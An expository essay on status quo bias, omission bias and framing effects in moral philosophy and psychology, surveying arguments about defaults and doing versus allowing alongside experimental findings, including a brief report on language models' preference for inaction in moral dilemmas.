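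Chappell describes an agent with such an ingrained habit of pulling switches that he would find it harder to stand back than to pull this one. Chappell thinks it would be absurd to require him to restrain himself, since somebody will die either way. Sartorio had discussed a similar case, in which the agent sets off the switch merely by breathing, and suggested counting the agent's dispositions among the natural circumstances. If we treat the habit in the same way, Henning's premises make Ben's death the default, so holding back would save Ben at Ann's expense, and the agent must not do it. Ben's claim to be left alone would then depend on a stranger's habits. Chappell adds that if habits belong to the natural course of events, it is unclear why the agent's deliberation doesn't too, in which case whatever he decides to do will count as letting things take their course.

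## Deciding what the status quo is and which options are equivalent

If an agent pulls switches out of habit, it is hard to say what letting things take their course would mean. All four positions face similar difficulties. Their supporters accept the symmetry requirement but disagree about which differences between cases are morally irrelevant. The main candidates are the wording of the options, who is affected, which outcome is the default, and whether somebody acts. Hardly anyone thinks wording matters in itself, so judging two cases differently when only the wording varies should be the clearest example of a mistake.

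### The same choice in different words

In a famous experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read how many people would be saved under each programme, and another read how many would die. The table shows the results as Bostrom and Ord report them.

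| Version | Programme | Wording | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Certain | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| Saved | Gamble | One-third chance that 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will | 28% |
| Die | Certain | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Die | Gamble | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 will | 78% |

The certain programme is the same in both versions, because saving 200 of the 600 people leaves 400 to die. The gamble is also the same in both, and it saves 200 people on average. It may be reasonable to prefer either the certain programme or the gamble, but most people in one group chose the first and most in the other chose the second. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have answered differently had they read the other version.

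Tversky and Kahneman thought that such answers violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions must lead to the same decision. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, quote them calling invariance an "essential condition for a theory of choice that claims normative status", meaning a theory of how people ought to choose. Theorists usually assume invariance without listing it as an axiom.

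Bostrom and Ord trace the effect to loss aversion. The "die" version suggests a starting point at which nobody dies, so every death looks like a loss, and only the gamble offers a chance of avoiding all losses. The "saved" version suggests a starting point at which nobody lives, so every survivor looks like a gain. The story contains both starting points, because the 600 people are alive now, which makes no deaths the status quo, but they will die if nobody steps in, which makes 600 deaths the default. A person could have a view about which is the right baseline, but both are the same in the two versions, so neither can justify choosing differently.

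### Wording as information

The psychologists Sher and McKenzie think that researchers have misunderstood what makes two descriptions equivalent. The usual standard is logical equivalence, meaning that if either description is true, the other must be too. For example, "80 per cent of patients survive for five years" is equivalent by this standard to "20 per cent of patients die within five years". People are more likely to accept a treatment when they read the survival figure, and researchers have generally regarded this as irrational.

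Sher and McKenzie reply that speakers don't choose their words at random. A listener may learn something about a doctor's beliefs from the doctor's choice to mention survival. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors mention survival 80 per cent of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't, and otherwise mention mortality. A patient who initially gives the treatment a 50 per cent chance of being better should raise that to two-thirds after hearing about survival, or lower it to a quarter after hearing about mortality.

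Sher and McKenzie argue that participants can learn different things from a survival figure and the matching mortality figure, even though anything that follows from one figure also follows from the other. Participants learn the figure because someone stated it in particular words, and "the speaker mentioned survival" is not logically equivalent to "the speaker mentioned mortality".

Sher and McKenzie therefore replace logical equivalence with information equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Their earlier article, *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, presents evidence that people tend to describe things in terms of what has increased. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half full if it used to be empty. Sher and McKenzie think that the inferences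 listeners draw from a speaker's wording justify many of the framing effects in which a single percentage can be described positively or negatively. They are less sure about choices between a certain result and a gamble, so their argument doesn't clearly excuse people's answers to the Asian disease problem.

A default can carry information too. If Thursday's operation is already booked, another doctor has presumably examined the patient and judged surgery worthwhile. A doctor who would not have booked the operation, but would not cancel it either, may be deferring to that judgement. To rule this out, the booking would have to be described as the result of something that carries no medical information, such as a clerical error.

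### An ethical reading of the two versions

The philosophers Sandra Dreisbach and Daniel Guevara have argued that the majority's answers about the Asian disease can be morally coherent. *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017), a critical blog post about an article they published in 2019, summarises their idea. "400 people will die" may suggest that the programme itself causes the deaths, in which case the choice is between doing certain harm and gambling with harm. "200 people will be saved" suggests a choice between a certain benefit and a gamble. People who think it is especially bad to cause certain harm might then choose the gamble when told that 400 will die and the certain programme when told that 200 will be saved.

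The blogger objected that the effect would surely remain if the text read "400 people will die of the disease", which names the cause of death. A commenter replied that "if we adopt this programme, 400 people will die of the disease" can still mean that the programme gives them the disease. The blogger then suggested "will still die of the disease", and the commenter agreed that this would probably work. Both were predicting how readers would respond, and neither cited an experiment testing the new wording.

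The story says only that the programmes "combat the disease", which could mean preventing infection or treating people who already have it. In her doctoral dissertation, *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, Dreisbach (2012) suggests that "saved" makes people think of a vaccine. The certain programme might be a proven vaccine with only 200 doses, and the gamble a plentiful but experimental one. Choosing the gamble would then expose 200 people to a danger they could have been protected from. "Will die" instead suggests people who are already infected. The certain programme might be a treatment that works for only some of them, while the gamble gives everybody the same chance, which could seem fairer.

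The two versions may lead readers to imagine different facts, and those who do aren't violating invariance. But both groups read that the country is *preparing* for an outbreak, so it is odd to suppose that one group pictures people who are already ill. It is also unclear whether choosing the experimental vaccine would harm the 200 people the proven vaccine would save. If nobody did anything, they would die with the others. The experimental vaccine harms them only if we count the proven vaccine as something they already have, and whether we should is a dispute about the baseline.

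*Doing, allowing, gains, and losses* (2018) defends a related hypothesis, that a change of baseline makes people classify the same action as doing harm instead of allowing it. On this account, people take risks to avoid causing extra deaths but are cautious when they are preventing some deaths and allowing others. This may describe people's judgements accurately, but a programme that does the same things to the same people in both versions can't do harm in one and only allow it in the other. Someone whose classification changes with the wording is still mistaken, though the mistake is about doing and allowing rather than risk.

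### The identity of those affected

Most moral philosophers agree that it doesn't matter who somebody is, apart from personal ties and features such as what they have done. But identity makes it harder to say whether two cases have been given the same verdict. Suppose a trolley is heading for Ann, Ben is on the side track, and a bystander leaves the trolley alone. In a second case Ann and Ben have swapped places, and the bystander leaves the trolley alone again. The bystander favoured Ben once and Ann once if we list the outcomes by name, but favoured the person on the side track both times if we list them by position. Whether the two choices are consistent therefore depends on which way of listing outcomes is right.

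Replacing someone is different from swapping two people's places. Job's new children can't make up for the ones who died, even if both families are equally good and their names don't matter. A conservative about value can therefore agree that it doesn't matter whether the existing statue is *David* or *Eve*, but still hold that it matters whether a statue already exists or would replace one that does.

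The table shows whether each difference can change the verdict when everything else is equal. The symmetry column gives the full version that Rachels and Tooley defended. Bostrom and Ord would leave the bottom row of that column open.

| Difference | Symmetry view | Conservatism about value | Doing/allowing distinction | Normative inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that carries no information | No | No | No | No |
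| Two people swapping places | No | No | No | No |
| Whether a valuable thing exists or would be a replacement | No | Yes | No | No |
| Which outcome is the default | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whether somebody does harm or allows it | No | No | Yes | No |

Each of the three rivals to the symmetry view adds a different exception. The differences are easy to miss because existing things usually survive by default and people usually do harm by changing the default, so one case can involve all three exceptions. Critics can also group the exceptions with effects of wording, as Lee and colleagues do when they call omission bias a moral instance of the framing effect.

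### When two outcomes count as one

A critic may hope to avoid these moral disputes by appealing only to coherence. Nobody can coherently prefer surgery to no surgery and also prefer no surgery to surgery. A doctor who would neither book the operation nor cancel it seems to do this, favouring no surgery when the operation isn't booked and surgery when it is already booked.

But the doctor can describe the outcomes in more detail. In one version, the choice is between surgery that the doctor has just arranged and no surgery for a patient who never had a booking. In the other, it is between surgery that goes ahead as planned and no surgery after a cancellation. These are four different outcomes, and the two choices involve different pairs of them, so the doctor's preferences don't contradict each other.

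Some detailed descriptions of options are obviously legitimate. Suppose a guest takes a slice of cake when two are left but declines when only one is left. The guest's preference between cake and no cake reverses, but the choices are consistent because taking the last slice would be rude, which makes it a different outcome from taking one of two.

If any difference in detail made two options different, however, no set of choices could be incoherent. A participant in the Asian disease experiment could say that 400 deaths described as deaths are a different outcome from 400 deaths described as a failure to save people. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed that how we value an outcome depends on how we see it. Nebel objects that this proposal would permit almost all framing effects, not just status quo bias.

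In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Rudeness can justify a preference, so taking the last slice is a different outcome from taking a slice when others remain. Using the word "saved" can't justify one, so the two descriptions of the certain programme describe the same outcome, and people who rank it differently in the two versions are incoherent.

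Under Broome's proposal, coherence can rule something out, but only after we have decided which differences justify a preference. As Nebel notes, Broome himself held that this step needs substantive assumptions about what is worth preferring, which coherence can't supply. In the case of the operation, we have to decide whether a booking could justify a preference. If the patient has arranged time off work and prepared for Thursday, a cancellation is plausibly worse than never having had a date. If the booking is just a computer entry that nobody has seen, it is hard to find a reason it would matter.

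So to show that the doctor is incoherent, a critic must first show that the booking is irrelevant. The charge of incoherence then adds little, because the critic has already shown that the doctor is wrong about bookings. The doctor also can't settle the dispute by pointing out that the four detailed outcomes are consistent, since participants who were misled by a change of wording could say the same.

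Defenders of the doing/allowing distinction are in the same position. They could treat "Ben dies because the bystander redirected the trolley" and "Ben dies because the trolley was already heading for him" as different outcomes. On Broome's proposal, they would then have to explain why that difference justifies a preference, as Kagan had challenged them to do. Or they could say that the difference lies in the bystander's conduct and isn't part of the outcome, in which case a test that compares only outcomes doesn't apply to their view.

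### Several candidates for the status quo

Anyone who thinks the status quo matters still has to say what it is. The poisoned-water story relied on two definitions, the present level of ability and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes, but there are others.

Nebel points out that what counts as the status quo depends on which feature we have in mind. A Coca-Cola drinker may care more about keeping the brand than the taste. Suppose the company had offered this drinker either the new formula under the old name or the old formula under a new name. Each option preserves the status quo in one respect and abandons it in another, so the drinker can't choose between them just by preferring the status quo.

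Nebel argues that we can reasonably care about the status quo even though it is ambiguous, because the same problem arises for things that clearly matter. A person's chance of a heart attack in the next ten years depends on which group of people we compare them with, and we don't stop caring about heart attacks for that reason. He suggests either finding the feature that matters for the comparison, or treating the bias as a preference for whatever the person *regards* as the status quo. The second suggestion works well as psychology but is much weaker as a justification, since an advertiser could then change what people have reason to prefer by drawing attention to a product's brand or its taste.

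The status quo can also depend partly on expectations. Nebel discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer. After years of failure she decides to become a painter, and trains herself to prefer a painter's life. Dorsey regards this as status quo bias. But Erin hadn't painted anything when she began, so her wish to be a painter would not have favoured the status quo if that were only what is true at present. Nebel says that to agree with Dorsey we have to count what Erin expects her life to be like as part of the status quo. He thinks we should understand Cohen's conservatism in this way too, as a bias towards what is actual and not just what is present.

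Sometimes people use "the status quo" to mean what they are entitled to. Dreisbach describes research by Kahneman in which people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a spring blizzard, but fair for a shop not to lower the price when its own cost for them fell. Kahneman's explanation was that customers feel entitled to the existing price. He added that they don't feel entitled to a temporary sale price, although that is the existing price while the sale lasts. Kamm objected that the two cases differ in more than the direction of the change, and that without the blizzard the price rise no longer seems obviously unfair. If she is right, people were not simply defending the current price and may have objected to the shop exploiting an emergency.

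### Diverting a trolley by holding one's breath

Henning distinguishes the default from inaction using a case in which a bystander can divert a trolley only by not breathing for 35 seconds. Holding one's breath involves no movement, so someone who equated inaction with keeping still would have to say that the bystander merely let the person on the side track die. That is hard to believe when the bystander diverted the trolley on purpose.

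A small change to the example leads the positions to different verdicts. Suppose that the trolley is heading for Ann, but a sensor will send it towards Ben if the bystander takes a single breath in the next 35 seconds. Ann is on the trolley's present course, but by default it will hit Ben, because the bystander will breathe without thinking about it. Holding one's breath would save Ben instead of Ann, so on Henning's view the bystander must not do it. Defenders of the doing/allowing distinction could well disagree, since on Woollard's account breathing seems to be part of the sequence that kills Ben, and 35 seconds of discomfort is a small burden to bear to avoid killing someone. Supporters of symmetry would say it makes no difference which of them the bystander saves.

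### What each position needs

Normative inertia needs the most precise account of the default. Henning's definition relies on the agent's background knowledge, which can include the circumstances, natural laws and what normally happens. The default therefore depends on when we ask. For example, it changes once a villain has set a trolley moving towards Ann.

The default also depends on what the bystander knows about other people. Suppose a second bystander, Carl, is about to redirect the trolley from Ann to Ben. Someone who knows this should apparently count Ben's death as the default, since Henning allows the default to include a killing. Henning's premises then imply that stopping Carl is wrong, because Ann would die instead of Ben. Yet on Henning's own view it would be wrong for Carl to kill Ben, and many people would think it permissible to stop him. Henning could avoid this result by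 leaving other people's wrongful plans out of the default, but he would then need moral judgements to identify the default.

Conservatives about value don't need to know what will happen by default to identify the status quo. If a flood is about to destroy *David*, the default is that the statue perishes, and they want to save it. Nebel suggests that in such a case we could describe preventing the destruction as the status quo, because the relevant feature is that the valuable thing continues to exist. This baseline is clear for a statue but less clear for a college or a culture, because conservatives have to decide which changes it could survive and which would replace it. They also need to choose a date for the baseline, since something that exists this year may have displaced something equally valuable last year.

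In drawing the doing/allowing distinction, Kamm uses what a person would have without the agent's help as the baseline, while Woollard uses what belongs to that person. Either baseline can differ from the present state of affairs. For example, a stolen car still belongs to its owner even while the thief has it. These baselines are less sensitive to wording and timing than a forecast, but they depend on a theory of what people are entitled to, which critics may reject.

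Even supporters of the symmetry view, who compare outcomes directly rather than against a baseline, have to decide what to include in an outcome. Most would count disappointment, broken plans and the cost of switching, all of which depend on what was in place beforehand. They would not count the bare fact that an option was in place, so they need a reason to separate that fact from its effects on people. The separation is easy for a booking that nobody knows about. It is harder for a town that has stood for centuries, because the effects of its existence are difficult to distinguish from the value of keeping it.

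## What experiments show about default and omission effects

Residents' wish to keep a centuries-old town is weak evidence that people favour the status quo as such, because the residents have memories there and moving is a lot of trouble. Psychologists and economists therefore invent a status quo in their experiments. They offer everyone the same options, tell some people that one option is already in place, and vary which option that is. If people tend to choose whichever option they were told is in place, memories can't be the reason.

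### Options labelled as the status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly in business courses. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses between four investments. In the neutral version, the student receives a large sum. In the other versions, much of the inheritance is already in one of the four investments. The student is told that the taxes and brokers' fees for moving it would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version.

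| Investment | Share choosing it when it was the status quo | When nothing was the status quo | When another investment was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Each investment was chosen more often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative to it. Some groups were tiny (only 18 students saw the moderate-risk shares as the status quo), so no single result proves much, but most of the other questions produced a similar pattern.

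Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to all these results. When an option was the status quo, its share was about 17.7 percentage points plus 83 per cent of its share in the neutral version. Two options that split people evenly in the neutral version would therefore split them 59 to 41 if one were the status quo. About one person in six simply choosing the status quo, while everyone else ignored the label, would produce this line. A small effect on everyone could produce a similar one, so we can't tell from the line how many people the label affected.

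In one experiment, each student played a water commissioner who had to divide a limited supply between a town and its farmers. The students were told how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, they gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 300,000, they gave 200,000. The difference between these averages was only about a quarter of the difference between the earlier allocations, and just 6 per cent of the students who read the higher figure kept to it.

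Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated some of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans. Participants again preferred the status quo when dividing a road-safety budget, choosing investments or considering job offers from colleges. They showed little sign of this preference when choosing the colour of a new car, although the students in the original study had shown it.

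Xiao and colleagues suggest that the costs and risks of changing could explain the difference. Changing jobs may mean moving house and making new friends, even if the question doesn't mention this, whereas changing the colour of a car on order only requires telling the dealer. Sher and McKenzie's point about information is also consistent with the difference. If a safety commission already spends 70 per cent of its budget on cars, somebody has presumably thought about the split, but people don't need expert advice about which colour they like. The replication found the weakest effect where participants had the least reason to defer to the status quo, which is some evidence that part of the effect in the other questions was a sensible response to what participants assumed.

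### Electricity and insurance

People in these experiments risked nothing, so economists also looked at choices about services people actually used. In *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) studied how California households valued a reliable electricity supply. Some households had much better service than others, and each household ranked several combinations of reliability and price. Of the households with more reliable service, 60.2 per cent ranked their own combination first, as did 58.3 per cent of those with less reliable service. According to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, fewer than 6 per cent of either group preferred the other group's combination.

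The two groups are unlikely to have had opposite tastes that matched their service by coincidence. But the households were not randomly assigned to their service, and people adapt. A household used to power cuts may own torches and a camping stove, and would then gain less from a better supply.

Motorists' insurance choices in New Jersey and Pennsylvania are clearer evidence, because new drivers had no policy to adapt to. Xiao and colleagues report that 75 per cent of Pennsylvanians kept the full right to sue, which was their default, while only 20 per cent of people in New Jersey paid extra to get it. Some drivers may have taken the default as a recommendation or never read the form. In a laboratory experiment on health insurance, the default influenced people's first decision, but the effect did not last when they made the decision repeatedly. Experience may therefore weaken the effect,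 although few people choose an insurance policy often enough to learn much.

### Separating the status quo from inaction

In nearly all these examples, people could keep the status quo by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron tested whether the status quo or inaction matters with the stories of Frank, who lost his shares in one company by not objecting, and Henry, who objected and kept his. Twenty participants ranked four characters in each of five stories by how bad each character would feel about the same disappointing outcome. The table shows the average ranks across the five stories, where a higher number means the character feels less bad.

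| | Ended up with what they had before | Ended up with something different |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 3.37 | 2.13 |
| Acted | 1.52 | 1.99 |

Participants expected Henry to feel worse than Frank, although Henry still had his original shares. They expected characters who acted to feel worse than those who did nothing, whether or not the characters kept their shares. Among characters who did nothing, they expected those who kept their shares to feel better than those who didn't, but among characters who acted, they expected the opposite. Ritov and Baron think that turning down an explicit offer makes it easy to imagine having accepted it, which would explain why participants expected Henry to feel worst.

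Ritov and Baron studied choices as well as predictions of regret. They had 50 people choose, for example, between insurance policies that differed in two respects. Participants first adjusted the options until they found them equally good. They then chose between them repeatedly on a computer while the experimenters varied which option was the status quo and which one would result if the participant did nothing. Because the options were about equally attractive, even a weak preference for the status quo or for doing nothing should have shown up.

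When the only thing that changed was which option resulted from inaction, participants changed their choice in about a quarter of the comparisons, and 72 per cent of those changes favoured inaction. When only the status quo changed, participants changed their choice about as often, but just 51 per cent of the changes favoured the status quo, which is no better than chance. The exception was when both options required action, where 62 per cent of the changes favoured the status quo. People may therefore have a modest preference for the status quo that they overlook when they can do nothing.

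Ritov and Baron conclude that at least part of what researchers had called status quo bias is omission bias. They acknowledge that participants had no time to get used to an imaginary policy. The experiment also included nothing that anyone could cherish, so it does not test Cohen's conservatism. It bears more directly on normative inertia, because participants favoured what would happen without a further decision rather than what they already had.

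### Vaccination

Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest risk of death from the vaccine that they would accept for their own child. Someone who cares only about the child's survival should accept any risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people set their limit well below that, and the reluctant ones accepted only about 5 in 10,000 on average.

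*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reviews a dispute about omission bias in vaccination decisions. Asch and colleagues linked the bias to parents' real decisions about the whooping cough vaccine. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb objected in 2003 that such findings did not establish a general omission bias. They thought that life-and-death choices about children might involve fixed beliefs that leave no room for trade-offs. They also doubted the method, because stating the exact risk at which one would stop vaccinating is an unfamiliar and complicated task, and a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be easier to interpret. When they offered that choice, with equal risks from the vaccine and the disease, a clear majority in each of their samples chose to vaccinate.

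Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new experiments that again found omission bias. They also found a small preference for whatever is normal, but it was too weak to explain the omission bias. Individuals differed a great deal, and some showed the opposite tendency.

Studies that find omission bias in the average response are compatible with studies that find most people don't show it. Suppose the risk from a disease is 10, and six parents in ten would accept a vaccine risk of up to 10, while the other four would accept no more than 2. Their average limit would be 6.8, well below the risk of the disease, yet most of them would vaccinate even if the vaccine were as risky as the disease. Omission bias would then be a strong tendency in a minority, but studies that report only an average could make it look like a mild tendency in everybody.

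### The tennis player and the witness

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) used simpler stories than the vaccine cases. In one, John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan Lendl and knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient of the house salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet when Lendl orders it unprompted. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. In the other story, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the driver who caused it, a resident of her town. She either tells the police that the innocent driver was to blame or says nothing. In both versions, the police fine the innocent driver.

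The original participants read all the endings of each story, and critics wondered whether this had encouraged them to draw a distinction they wouldn't otherwise have drawn. Jamison and colleagues therefore showed each of 313 Americans just one ending of each story. People still rated the harmful action as more immoral than the harmful silence, by 0.45 standard deviations for John and 0.47 for Ellen. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an action rather than from silence.

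A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations means there is about a 62 per cent chance that a random person who read about the action would give a harsher rating than a random person who read about the silence. With no difference between the groups, the chance would be 50 per cent. The effect is reliable, but the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

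These stories aren't perfect tests of the doing/allowing distinction, because John's recommendation is deceitful and Ellen's statement is a lie to the police. Someone who thinks harming and allowing harm are equally bad could still condemn the action more for its deception. Rachels's cousin cases are better matched in this respect.

A preregistered meta-analysis combined 49 results from 21 samples in 13 articles and found an average effect of *g* = 0.45, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or large. The effect was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions about what to do. There were some signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for it. The 21 samples are too few to establish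 when the effect is strongest.

### Punishing people who act and people who don't

In most of these studies, participants judged imaginary people at no cost to themselves. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) used a game with real money, in which one harm required both an action and an omission. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units of money, which would cost a victim 120. Two other players could then undo the loss by pressing green buttons, at a total cost of 40. If the red player pressed and neither green player did, a bystander who had lost nothing could propose fines for any of the three. The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and the bystander and the victim shared the cost of imposing them.

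The red player gained 40 by acting, and the green players together saved 40 by failing to help. Bystanders still punished acts more. In this version, they proposed fining only the red player on 15 per cent of occasions, only the green players on 5 per cent, both on 35 per cent and nobody on 45 per cent. In a later experiment with two players of each kind, the average proposed punishment was greater for acts than for omissions in all 23 groups.

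But many participants treated acts and omissions alike. After the first experiment, participants rated how fair it was to punish each kind of player. Thirty per cent gave both the same rating, though this could also mean they thought punishing either was equally unfair. Fifty-one per cent thought it fairer to punish the people who acted, and 19 per cent those who failed to help. Of the participants who proposed any punishment when they could have fined either kind of player, 78 per cent proposed at least once to punish an omission.

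Handfield and colleagues suspected that people punish acts more than omissions because doing so is usually more efficient. Punishing someone who litters on a beach takes one fine, but punishing everyone who walked past the litter without picking it up would take dozens. To test this, they included a version in which two people had to act, but only one had to fail to help, for the harm to occur, which made punishing the omission more efficient. The effect was modest, about half the size of the preference for punishing acts.

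A defender of the doing/allowing distinction would expect this preference, since the red player takes money from the victim, while the green players only decline to spend their own. The game therefore doesn't show that people who punish acts more are mistaken, but it does show that the distinction is less universal than philosophers sometimes suggest when they appeal to what "most people" think.

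### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording effects have been studied separately. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. Each experiment compared two descriptions of a moral choice, one in terms of good outcomes, such as lives saved, and one in terms of the corresponding bad outcomes, such as lives lost. In experiments where each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations.

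That figure is probably too high. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, and suspiciously many published results were only just statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results to stand in for the missing studies, which reduced the average effect to 0.22. At that size, if answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. Such corrections are inexact, but the effect of wording on moral judgement is likely to be small.

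The 146 experiments also cover a narrow range of scenarios. Most results came from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or a version of it with different numbers or a different catastrophe. Only 25 came from scenarios in which no lives were at risk. The effect was not significantly smaller in those scenarios, but they provide little evidence about how wording affects judgements of lying, theft or unfairness.

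Most of these experiments also can't show whether an average shift of this size comes from slight changes in nearly everybody or complete reversals by a few people. To tell these apart, researchers would have to show the same people both wordings, and only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed used this design.

### Swapping the default

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In his scenario, a stranger tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program and that someone plugged them in by mistake. They can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or return to reality. About 46 per cent of students told nothing about their real life chose to stay. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed. When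 it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, the students split evenly.

Most people refuse to enter the machine in Nozick's original version. If they cared only about living in reality, most students should also have chosen to leave the machine for a life in Monaco, but half stayed. This is evidence that people refuse to plug in partly because they are reluctant to give up their present lives. It doesn't show that only the status quo matters, since slightly more than half of the students left when they knew nothing about the life awaiting them.

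The reversal also changes more than the default, because a student who leaves the machine gives up every friend and project they have ever known. In 2014 the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to avoid this problem by asking people to choose for a stranger who has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality. The stranger therefore has no single status quo, and the person choosing has nothing to lose. About 84 per cent of Weijers's participants had rejected the machine in Nozick's version, but slightly more than half thought the machine would be best for the stranger. The change could be due partly to removing the status quo and partly to choosing for somebody else, since people may be more willing to put a stranger's enjoyment first.

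Researchers have used the same kind of reversal on language models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found a stronger preference for inaction in the models. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, which human participants did not. A habit of saying "no" would look like omission bias in the larger test by Lee and colleagues, which used 218 pairs of questions. The rate of double "no" answers in that test ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the smallest Gemma 3 model, and larger models in the same family had lower rates. The rates would have been lower on ordinary dilemmas, since Lee and colleagues had selected cases on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. They had no human participants, so they couldn't compare the models with people. In *Robustness of large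 language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, so a single wording is an unreliable guide to any model's moral views. Many of the models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and the companies have since released several newer generations.

### Loss aversion and inertia

Loss aversion, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler used to explain status quo bias, fits many of the examples, such as the drivers who kept the right to sue. But if people measure losses from what they already have, whether an option changed the status quo should have mattered more to Ritov and Baron's participants than it did. Ritov and Baron point out that loss aversion can still explain their results if people instead measure losses from the result of doing nothing.

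Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that loss aversion isn't needed to explain status quo bias, because people need a motive to change anything and have none if the change would leave them equally well off. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia, and whether they would swap it for one from the other city if this took hardly any effort. More than 85 per cent kept their coin. Nobody would call swapping one quarter for another a painful loss, so loss aversion doesn't explain this result. The experiment is also close to the case of Joel and his banknotes, and Henning would say that the students who kept their coins chose rationally.

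Exact ties are rare, but Gal adds that most preferences are vague. A person may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from roughly $3 to $7. That person won't pay more than $3 for the mug or sell it for less than $7, which looks like loss aversion but may only mean that the person has no reason to trade. However, when Dubourg and colleagues asked people which prices they were unsure about, the ranges for buying and selling mostly didn't overlap, which is a problem for this explanation. Gal replies that the questions didn't measure the relevant kind of vagueness.

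Inertia is a good explanation when the options are about equally good, as in the choices Ritov and Baron presented. It is a poor explanation of why parents refuse a vaccine they know is safer than the disease, because they have a motive to vaccinate. They must also care about something else, such as not causing their child's death themselves.

### Causation and intention

Many psychologists think that people judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions because they see a closer causal link between an action and its result. On this view, the harm would have happened anyway if the person who failed to prevent it had been absent. Jamison and colleagues found that participants rated the harmful actions as more causal than the silences, by 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. However, they asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which seems to measure foresight rather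 than causation.

Handfield and colleagues asked about causation more directly. Participants agreed more strongly that pressing the red button caused the loss (5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7) than that failing to press the green one did (4.4). But participants who saw a bigger causal difference were not detectably more inclined to punish acts. With only 23 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a connection. The wording may also have mattered, since people can agree that an omission was "one of the causes" while thinking that an act causes harm more directly.

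Intention is a somewhat better supported explanation. Both of Spranca, Minsk and Baron's stories describe what the character is thinking, but Jamison and colleagues found that people still saw the actions as more intentional than the omissions, by 0.28 standard deviations for John and 0.58 for Ellen. This is a reasonable inference in ordinary life, because somebody who says nothing may not have noticed the danger, or may have been too slow or too shy to speak, whereas people rarely recommend a salad dressing by accident. If participants brought this assumption to the stories, they judged the actions more harshly partly because they took acting as evidence of intent.

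Intention can't be the whole explanation. Spranca, Minsk and Baron let their participants compare the endings side by side, partly to show them that John's plan was the same in each, and many still judged the action worse. Participants who noticed that only John's conduct differed, and thought this mattered, were making the same judgement as defenders of the doing/allowing distinction.

### Norms and regret

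*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) tries to explain preferences for inaction, defaults and the status quo together, using Kahneman and Miller's norm theory. According to this theory, people react more strongly to abnormal events because they can easily imagine things having gone normally. Someone who crashes on an unfamiliar route home seems to have more to regret than someone who crashes on the usual one. If inaction is normal, an action that turns out badly will attract more regret and blame.

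The theory predicts that the effect should shrink or reverse when action is expected, and it sometimes does. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found that when things have already gone badly and people expect a change, they think someone who does nothing and fails again will feel more regret than someone who acts and fails. Feldman and colleagues conclude that inaction is not always the norm. This flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any result can fit the theory if researchers decide what was normal after seeing the data.

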